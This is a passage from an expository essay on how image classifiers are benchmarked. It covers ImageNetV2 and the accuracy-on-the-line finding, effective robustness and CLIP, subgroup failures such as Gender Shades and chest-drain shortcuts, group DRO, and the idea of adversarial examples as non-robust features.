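A second explanation is that more of the new pictures show several things. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, relabelled ImageNetV2 and found two or more valid labels on 47.9% of its images. When Beyer and colleagues relabelled the original images in 2020, they found multiple labels on only about 16%. If a model has to guess which object the official label names, it will guess wrong more often on a test with more such pictures.

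Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. The models' top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that models do about as well on the new images as on the old.

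The two relabellings aren't comparable, though. Annotators chose from up to eight suggested labels for the original images and from twenty for ImageNetV2. A longer list produces more valid labels, which make it easier for a model to be right. In a sample of 1,000 images from each set, Shankar and colleagues had found several labels on 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones. ReImageNet's figure for the whole original set, 33.3%, also suggests that 16% was much too low.

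Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was about ten points lower on images with several objects. By a rough calculation, if ImageNetV2 has 4.4 percentage points more of these images, that would lower models' accuracy by less than half a point. Even a difference of 32 percentage points would lower it by only about three. When Anzaku and colleagues scored models on how many of an image's labels they could name, the typical model still did worse on ImageNetV2 in most comparisons between images with the same number of labels.

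Neither explanation accounts for the human results. The five trained labellers of 2020 did about equally well on both test sets, while the models lost five to eight percentage points. That comparison accepted any valid label, so a different share of pictures with several objects can't have caused the gap. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues also found no significant change in average human accuracy, even on the new images that were hardest for models.

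Because of the selection bias, the new pictures are a little harder than the old ones, in the sense that fewer crowd workers accept them. It was therefore wrong to say that models fail on new pictures that are just as easy. The added difficulty lowers the models' accuracy by several points and has almost no effect on trained people. People without the training, or without the time to consult a guide, might also lose some accuracy.

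### Why the models fall on a line

Recht and colleagues found that accuracies on the old and new data fit a straight line best when converted to probits. The probit of an accuracy is the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%. The probit scale stretches differences near 100%, so going from 97% to 98% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%.

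They offer a simple model of how a line could arise, while warning that it may not be the true reason. Every image has a difficulty τ, and difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Every classifier has a skill s, and it gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the chance that τ plus a random draw from a standard normal distribution is below s. The sum of the two is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so the classifier's accuracy on the whole test is

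accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

The probit of a model's accuracy is (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), where s is the model's skill and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the test's difficulties. On a second test with different μ and σ, the probit is still linear in s, so plotting the models' probits on one test against those on the other gives a straight line. If the new test is harder but its difficulties are equally spread out, the line has slope 1 and every model loses the same amount on the probit scale.

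The seven CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues list had original accuracies between 85.6% and 98.4%. On the new test set, they lost between 2.9 and 12.5 points, but their losses were nearly equal on the probit scale, between 0.42 and 0.47.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test, on several datasets, whether accuracy on new data follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original test data. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. The fit was nearly as good for satellite photographs from later years, but looser for wildlife cameras in new places. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by copying the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as deep networks.

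More training data of the same kind, longer training, and changes to a model's settings all raised accuracy on both tests, but models still followed the same linear relationship between old and new test accuracy. This is a mixed result for the view that scale closes the gap with people, because more data improves accuracy on new pictures only as much as the improvement on old ones would predict.

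The derivation assumes that one ranking of images by difficulty applies to every classifier. This assumption is more plausible for networks alone, which share many errors, than for networks and people together. If people find different images hard, there is no reason to expect their accuracy to fall on the networks' line.

### Measuring distance from the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the line into a baseline. Let β(x) be the accuracy on new data that the line predicts for a model with accuracy x on the original test. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new data minus this prediction:

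ρ = new accuracy − β(original accuracy).

For ImageNetV2, the line in plain percentages is β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, where x is a model's accuracy on the original test. Suppose model A scores 80% on the original test and 68.6% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness is zero, because its predicted accuracy is also 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%. If model B scores 70% on the original test and 65% on ImageNetV2, it is 7.5 points above its predicted 57.5%, so its effective robustness is 7.5 points.

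B is still the worse classifier on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on new data when a developer alters a model. If B were A after some special training, its relative robustness would be 65 − 68.6, or −3.6 points, and the training would have made the model worse on new data. This has happened with training on adversarial examples, which gave models an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness to small changes between neighbouring video frames but lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

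Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that only training on larger and more varied collections helped on several kinds of new photographs, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, one trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above, and Noisy Student was 1.1 points above. Another network, trained on 300 million pictures, was slightly below the line. Noisy Student had been far more accurate than people on artificially distorted photographs, so success with noise and faded contrast is a poor guide to accuracy on new, unaltered photographs.

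Effective robustness can also be measured for people. Under multi-label scoring, AdvProp fell from 93.6% on the original images to 88.3% on ImageNetV2, and FixRes fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. Labeller B's original score, 94.7%, lies between theirs, so a model with that score should get about 89% on the new images. Labeller B got 93.9%, an effective robustness of nearly five points. Two models make a crude baseline, and each score has a margin of about two points, but none of the exceptions above came close to Labeller B's result.

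### ObjectNet and CLIP

ImageNetV2 imitates the original test as closely as possible, whereas ObjectNet deliberately differs from it. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes ObjectNet as 50,000 photographs that Mechanical Turk workers took with their phones, showing everyday objects with varied backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations. A chair may be lying on its side on a bed, for example. Of ObjectNet's 313 categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet's classes.

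The original study reported that leading models' performance was 40–45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the study had tested the models on whole cluttered scenes instead of individual objects. Cropping each picture to its object improved performance by 20–30%, so clutter caused much of the drop, but a substantial part remained. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet were generally also more accurate on ObjectNet, though at a much lower level. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, a line relating accuracy on the two datasets explained 95% of the variation among standard models.

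The first models far above the line were OpenAI's CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with their captions. In zero-shot classification, a CLIP model compares a photograph with a short written description of each class and chooses the best match, without any training on ImageNet's labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tested this method on seven collections of unaltered images. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the other collections was up to 75% smaller than for ImageNet-trained models. If an ordinary model fell from 80% to 60%, a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would fall only to 75% in the best case. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes the larger CLIP as the first image–text model whose robustness was comparable to that of people, though with some loss of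 accuracy on ImageNet itself.

Effective robustness is harder to interpret for zero-shot models because these models, like the multimodal ones, have not learned which of several objects ImageNet's labels tend to name. This lowers a model's ImageNet score and therefore the score the line predicts for it on new data, so the model may seem robust partly because the prediction was too low. On a collection with one clear object per picture, losing five points on ImageNet this way would add about five points of effective robustness.

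This can't be the whole story. On sketches, and on paintings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, CLIP models beat ImageNet-trained models outright.

Further training can also bring a model back to the line. Miller and colleagues further trained ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 or satellite pictures. Accuracy rose on both the old and new data, but the networks ended up on the same line as those trained from scratch. Before the further training, the ImageNet networks had been above the CIFAR-10 line. Networks further trained on wildlife pictures, however, ended up on a line of their own. A developer who adapts a robust model to one benchmark may therefore gain accuracy there but lose some robustness.

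### What made CLIP different

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in learning from captions, using a different training objective, and training on 400 million pictures from the web. To separate these factors, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used ImageNet pictures that had text attached. They trained CLIP-style models on the pictures and text, and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures with class labels. On most of the new test sets, both kinds showed roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new data, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models. The researchers concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from its training pictures and owes little to the captions or the training objective. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* disputes the conclusion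 about captions.

If the pictures are responsible, the earlier worry about noise and blur extends to sketches. CLIP may do well on them because its training data from the web included nearly the same ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that the LAION-400M collection had near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of drawings. ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. A CLIP model got 69% of the duplicated sketches right, but only 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart.

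That correlation doesn't prove that the close counterparts help, since common ways of drawing a thing may also be easy to recognise. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every LAION picture that was more similar to a test picture than that test picture's closest match in ImageNet's training set. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining LAION pictures. Accuracy fell on some test sets but only slightly overall, so near-copies of the test pictures explain little of CLIP's advantage.

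CLIP's remaining accuracy is still not evidence that it can recognise sketches without having learned from sketches. The procedure equalises the distance to the nearest training picture, but not the number of pictures at about that distance. LAION may contain thousands of moderately similar drawings of dogs where ImageNet has one. The researchers also measured similarity using a CLIP model's internal features, which could miss resemblances that matter to another network.

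Quantity alone does not explain the advantage either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues picked the 100 million pictures in LAION-400M most similar to six common test sets, and a CLIP model trained on these performed about as well as one trained on twice as many. Together with Fang and colleagues' result, this suggests that the advantage comes from having many varied pictures of the relevant things, including drawings and odd viewpoints. This supports a modest version of the scaling view, in which larger collections help because they cover more of the kinds of pictures a model will later be given.

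None of these measurements includes the multimodal models of 2026. The ImageNet line would be a questionable baseline for them anyway, because it describes networks trained on ImageNet.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found the clearest failure in Camelyon17, a medical task in which a model decides whether a small patch of breast tissue contains tumour. They trained models on patches from some hospitals and tested them on patches from another, where the staining and imaging were different. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, but training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it.

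The skill model needs more than one number per classifier here. Two networks can both reach 95% accuracy while relying to different degrees on recognising tumours and on recognising how a particular laboratory stains its slides, but only recognising tumours helps at another hospital. The chest X-ray models that relied on markers and image edges had the same problem.

Artificial noise can also weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original pictures and on altered ones, depending on the kind of noise. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, a line explained only 44% of the variation among models. It explained 93% when they added noise of similar strength but with the same statistical structure as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs.

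The relation can also reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on old data have lower accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when wrong training labels are combined with nuisance features, which carry no real information about the class. A model can fit a wrong label only by using something other than the object, such as these features. Using them may not hurt accuracy until they change in new data. ImageNet has many wrong labels, but its models still closely follow the linear relation on ImageNetV2, so label noise alone is not enough to reverse it.

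### A gain from 97% to 98%

The ImageNet formula is unsuitable for classifiers this accurate because it was fitted to models that scored between 21% and 83%. It would give even a perfect classifier only 90.8% on ImageNetV2. The CIFAR-10 results cover this range. With the probit loss of 0.45 shared by those models, a classifier that scores 97% on the original test should score about 92.4% on the new one, and one that scores 98% should score about 94.6%.

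Most of the improvement carries over to the new test. The better model's error rate is a third lower than the first model's on the old test (2% versus 3%) and a little under 30% lower on the new one (5.4% versus 7.6%). But the better model's error rate is still more than twice as high on the new test as on the old one. If a person scores 97% on both tests, the first model would tie with them on the old test and be between four and five points behind on the new one.

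This forecast works because somebody had already measured the line relating accuracy on those two tests. A hospital using a tumour classifier that scored 97% elsewhere has no such line, and on Camelyon17 the old score was almost no help in predicting the new one. The hospital would learn more by labelling a few hundred patches of its own. If the true accuracy there is about 90%, testing on 400 patches, each from a different patient, would estimate it to within three points.

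## Are errors concentrated in groups that the average hides?

A hospital that tests a tumour classifier on 400 of its own patches learns the classifier's overall accuracy on its patients, but the classifier could still miss most tumours of one rare type. Accuracy is an average over all the subgroups in the test. A subgroup is a part of the data that shares a property, such as a tumour type, a camera model or an age group.

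### How much a small subgroup can hide

Suppose a classifier is 97% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on a subgroup that makes up 2% of the data. The subgroup's 40% error rate contributes 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 percentage points, to the overall error rate of 3%. The other 2.2 points come from the remaining 98% of the data, where accuracy is 1 − 0.022/0.98, or about 97.8%, slightly above the average.

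In a test of 1,000 images, the subgroup of 20 accounts for eight of the 30 errors. Raising the subgroup's accuracy to 97.8% would raise overall accuracy by less than 0.8 points. The margin of error on a test of this size is 1.1 points, so neither the failure nor the repair would stand out in the average.

If the overall error rate is e, a subgroup with share w of the data can have an error rate as high as e/w. A classifier with 97% overall accuracy could be only 70% accurate on a subgroup with 10% of the data, or 40% accurate on one with 5%. It could get every item wrong in a subgroup with 3% of the data.

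The average also changes with the makeup of the data. At a clinic where this subgroup makes up 20% of patients, the same classifier would be about 90.2% accurate, even though its accuracy within each group is unchanged.

### Three gender classifiers in 2017

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018, *Gender Shades*) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing face benchmarks, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which Buolamwini and Gebru grouped into lighter (the first three) and darker (the last three). They labeled each person's gender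 from names, titles and appearance, and the programs could answer only male or female.

The table shows error rates in percent.

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Grouping the results by skin type or gender alone understates the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 12.9% for darker-skinned people and 10.7% for women, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

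The average score on an older benchmark would have hidden most of this disparity. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's program had the same error rate for each group on a test with that makeup, it would score about 97.8%.

The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether picture quality could explain the gap. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set wrong and made no other errors. The lack of errors on lighter-skinned women is weak evidence, because there were only about 27 of them and the true error rate could be as high as 10%. But the gap between darker-skinned women and men is based on much larger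 groups. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that skin colour may not be the direct cause, because it may go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data. The companies had not published what that data contained.

These error rates describe products from 2017. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports that the findings informed advocacy that led to fundamental changes in how developers build face datasets.

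### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Buolamwini and Gebru chose their groups in advance, but in medical images the subgroup that matters may not be in any record. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, among other tasks. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. He then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain.

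The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, and using the drain as a shortcut works well on the test. A hospital would want the network to find untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill.

Other subgroups were hard for different reasons. A network that detects hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but it found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of 38 fractures that the radiologist described as subtle. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but accounted for about seven of the 12 misses.

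Rarity alone doesn't make a subgroup hard. In a collection of limb X-rays, only 11% of the abnormal cases showed metal hardware, but a network detected these best, with an AUC of 0.98. Its AUC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which was present in 43% of the abnormal cases. The original labels had marked only 60% of those joints as abnormal, so part of that poor result comes from the labels. A subgroup may therefore have many errors because of bad labels, a shortcut, or too few examples, which match the three ways of reading the remaining errors.

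*Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subgroups, which do not always match the information developers have about each image.

### Searching when nobody knows the subgroup

The radiologist found the drains by reading X-rays one at a time, which is slow and depends on someone noticing the pattern. A program can do part of the search by turning each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar numbers, and then looking for clusters with many errors. A person then describes what the items in a cluster have in common and tests that description on new items.

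Even simple clustering can find groups where errors are concentrated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered X-rays of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. The same method didn't usefully separate the subgroups in the limb X-rays.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate method with three steps:

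1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP gives every picture an embedding. It can also place phrases among the pictures they describe.
2. **Cluster.** Domino assumes that each item belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, mix of labels and mix of answers from the classifier. The program alternates between estimating which group each item belongs to and adjusting the groups to fit.
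3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase closest to what is left. For a group of broccoli pictures, the subtraction removes what all broccoli pictures share, so the best phrase might be "pizza".

In the second step, the program looks for the groups that make the data most probable. For an item with embedding z, label y and classifier answer ŷ, group j contributes

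P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

The number γ sets how much errors affect the way Domino clusters pictures. At γ = 0, Domino clusters them by appearance alone. At a large γ, it groups them mainly by their label and the wrong answer they received, even if they look different.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings, each with a known subgroup on which the classifier had low accuracy. In some settings, the subgroup was rare in the training data. In others, it had many wrong labels or broke a correlation that the classifier could have learned. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, it ranked the correct name for the subgroup first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases.

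Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the known subgroups, so finding nothing with it is poor evidence that a classifier has no weak subgroup. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. For subgroups that broke a correlation in natural images, the much simpler method of sorting items by their label and the classifier's answer did better than Domino's clustering. That makes sense for the cows and camels, where the cows that the ground model classifies as camels are exactly the cows on sand.

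The choice of embedding matters too. On natural images, Domino did much worse with the classifier's own features than with CLIP's, except when the subgroup broke a correlation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a likely reason. Training encourages a network to discard details unrelated to the class, such as small differences in how a scanner records an image. If those details cause errors, the affected images may not be close together in the network's feature space, and clustering will miss them.

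A multimodal model could now generate the description directly from the pictures in a group, without a fixed list of phrases. The description would still be a guess about where the classifier fails, and it could be wrong even if it reads well.

### Do the groups lead people to the right conclusion?

Johnson and colleagues tested how people interpret such groups. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in photographs of everyday scenes and collected its failures on five objects, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 pictures. For each group, they wrote down what kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors.

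The researchers then gathered up to 40 pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Groups from | Correct descriptions | Pictures matching the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
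| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino helped, and its lead over random errors is too large to be chance, but PlaneSpot's lead could be chance. About half the beliefs the students formed from PlaneSpot's groups were wrong, even though they found those groups easier to describe than random errors.

Descriptions that fit most of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods cause this by looking for errors. Suppose a model detects giraffes behind fences as well as it detects other giraffes. A method could still group the model's few failures on fenced giraffes, and anyone who saw that group would conclude that fences are the problem, because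 they wouldn't see all the fenced giraffes that the model detected.

People also interpreted the same pictures differently. The three students who saw each Domino or PlaneSpot group all gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the groups, and gave three different explanations for 30%. The study was small and used students, so a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better. But a developer who collects more photographs of fenced giraffes based on one such group could be wasting the effort.

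### Bad groups that are only bad luck

Chance also produces groups with many errors. If a model is 90% accurate on a group and the test has 60 items from it, the 95% margin of error is about 7.6 points, so the model could easily score 83% or 97% on those items.

Suppose a developer splits a test into 100 groups of 60 items each, and the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group. On average, three or four groups will score below 82%. The worst group will score 80% or less about three times out of four. A developer who reported that the model "fails on twice as many images" in that group would be reporting a difference caused only by chance.

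The developer could keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 groups below 5% by flagging only groups with at least 16 errors, or an accuracy of 73% or less. But this would usually miss a group on which the model's true accuracy is 80%, because such a group would have that many errors only about 13% of the time.

Testing on fresh items solves this better. A group that scored 80% by luck will score about 90% on new items, while a group the model really does fail on will score low again. The developer needs to test only the few suspicious groups, and can collect more than 60 items for each. Fresh items also fix the giraffe problem, as long as someone picks them by the description and not by whether the model got them wrong.

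Large failures are easier to confirm. In the opening example, the subgroup had only 20 of the test's 1,000 items, but eight errors would be almost impossible if the model were 97.8% accurate on that subgroup.

### ImageNet's errors by pose, size and background

Finding out whether errors on ImageNet are concentrated in certain groups requires more than class labels. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to describe all 50,000 validation images. Annotators compared each image with three typical pictures of its class, chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them most confidently, and ticked how it differed from them. The 16 options included pose, background, colour, texture, a smaller or larger object, darker lighting and an object in the way. Annotators also explained their choices in words, and the researchers used these explanations to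 pick one main difference per image.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured concentration by the error ratio, which is the error rate on images with a certain difference divided by the error rate on all images:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on the group) / (1 − overall accuracy).

A ratio of 1 means errors are as common in the group as elsewhere. In the opening example, the ratio is 40/3, or about 13.

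The pattern was much the same across more than 2,200 models. They did well on images with an unusual pose or background, and on objects that filled more of the picture than usual. They did worst on unusual textures, objects partly hidden behind something else, and unusual types within a class, such as a minivan in the class of cars. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the error rates on these three groups were 2.0 to 2.1 times the overall rate, so it got about a third of such images wrong.

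The difference is real, but these groups contain few of the errors. Only about 1,000 of the 50,000 images have texture, a hidden object or an unusual type as their main difference. At twice the usual error rate, they would account for about 4% of the transformer's errors. Pose and background are the main difference in nearly 30,000 images, so they can account for far more errors even though models handle them well. The panel that reviewed ViT-3B's mistakes also found them spread across many pairs of classes. No single group of this kind explains most of the remaining errors on ImageNet.

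The results look different when images are grouped by both the kind of object and the type of difference. The transformer was good at dogs in unusual poses, and its mistakes on dogs were more closely associated with unusual breeds and with other objects in the picture. For snakes and boats, hidden objects were a particular problem. The 16 differences and 17 broad kinds of object give 272 combinations, many with only a handful of images, so chance must account for some of these patterns.

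Other errors in these groups may come from wrong labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's official labels against the 2020 relabelling and found them least accurate on the same kinds of images where the best models were least accurate. Another weakness is that a network chose the typical pictures, and a different network might have chosen others.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on altered copies of the images. Randomly changing the colours lowered the error ratio for unusual colours but raised it for unusual poses. Blurring the images lowered the ratio for texture but also raised it for pose. They interpret these increases as a side effect of the training, but the way the ratio is calculated could account for some of them. If every image belongs to exactly one group, the average error ratio, weighted by group size, is always 1. When one group's ratio falls,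 another group's ratio has to rise, even if the model makes no more errors on that second group than before.

### Training for the worst group

Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem. It is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, so it rises only if the model improves there. But it is comparable only between tests with the same groups, because splitting a test into more and smaller groups lowers the figure, partly by chance. With one item per group, it would be 0% for any model that makes an error.

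Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried to raise worst-group accuracy by changing how the model learns. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, pastes birds onto backgrounds, usually waterbirds onto water and landbirds onto land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way was 97.3% accurate on average and 60.0% accurate on the worst group, almost the same figures as in the opening example. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and blond men were rare, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

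Ordinary training minimises the model's average loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the labels. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss on g).

Each group has a weight. When a group's loss is high, the program raises its weight, so the model learns more from that group's images.

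This did little at first, because large networks can memorise their training images. Both methods reached almost perfect accuracy on every group in training, so no group had a high loss for group DRO to reduce. On the celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as the ordinary model's. Group DRO became effective when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from memorising, by either penalising large weights or ending training early. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs rose to 86.7%, while average accuracy was only 1.3 points below the ordinary model's. A simpler method, showing the rare groups more often during training, also helped on both image datasets but failed on a language task.

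The table shows whether the errors on Waterbirds disappeared or moved to other groups. The last two columns convert the accuracies into errors on 10,000 images with the same mix of groups as the training set, assuming that waterbirds on land are always the worst group.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Errors on waterbirds on land (117 images) | Errors on all other images |
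|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 | 47 | 223 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 | 27 | 233 |
| With a strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 18 | 322 |
| Also adjusted for group size | 93.7 | 90.5 | 11 | 619 |

Group DRO alone removed 20 errors from the worst group, waterbirds on land, and added about ten elsewhere. The last step, which gives small groups even more emphasis, removed seven errors from that group and added nearly 300 elsewhere. The early gains were therefore mostly real improvements, while later steps added far more errors on other birds than they removed from the worst group. The last step would still reduce the total number of errors if waterbirds on land made up more than about a third of the images the model had to classify.

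Group DRO requires someone to list the groups and record which group each training image belongs to, so it could not have helped with the chest drains before the radiologist noticed them. *Beyond Metadata* describes later methods that need fewer group labels. Some concentrate on examples that are hard for the model, and others retrain only a network's last layer. But they still tend to assume that developers have some idea what the groups are.

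Wrong labels can also mislead this kind of training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if one group has many more wrong labels than the others, a model can equalise the losses only by memorising those labels. In the limb X-rays, 40% of degenerative joints were labelled normal. Group DRO would give the X-rays of degenerative joints extra weight because their loss would be high, and the network would learn more from both the wrong labels and the right ones.

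## How much do rare errors matter when inputs are selected?

Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy both measure performance on inputs drawn at random, from all the data or from one group. They are a poor guide once somebody searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Even 100 independent random attempts have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a classifier with 97% accuracy. At 99.9% accuracy, the same chance requires about 3,000 attempts, which a program can easily make.

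A search can find a classifier's errors even when no one is trying to fool it. For example, a developer who generates 1,000 answers to a question and keeps the one the classifier rates highest may keep one that it rated wrongly.

### The worst small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it while people still see the original class. Researchers fix the allowed size of the change in advance. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark of tiny photographs, each image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the usual limit is eight steps up or down for each value. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

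robust accuracy = share of images x for which the answer to x + δ is correct for every δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255.

The formula puts colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, but counted in whole steps, one image has up to 17^3,072 allowed versions, or about 10^3,780, and a single wrong answer among them counts as a failure. Nobody can check them all, so researchers run several strong search programs and count an image as robust if none of the programs finds an error. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that the resulting robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better search might find errors these programs missed. One ordinary network in their study classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

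### Features that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many adversarial examples come from features that really predict the class. Many researchers had treated them as aberrations, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the huge number of possible images.

Here, a feature is any number f(x) that can be computed from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when someone makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails the robustness test is non-robust.

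An invented example shows how a feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose a faint pattern shifts each of the 3,072 colour values by one step, in one direction for cats and in the opposite direction for dogs. Other variation, with a standard deviation of 20 steps per value, hides the pattern from people. If the values vary independently, averaging them shrinks that variation to 20/√3,072, or 0.36 steps, so a program that checks the average can tell the animals apart 99.7% of the time. But moving each value two steps in the opposite direction reverses the pattern, and the program is then wrong 99.7% of the time.

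To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave that class, and used the class as the label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog marked "frog", for instance. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on normal images with correct labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

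| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, class fixed by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most surprising, because every dog in its training set might be labeled "frog". A network that learned from what people see would then label the test dogs "frog" too and score close to zero.

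In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features a robust network uses. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good robust accuracy.

### Replies to the experiment

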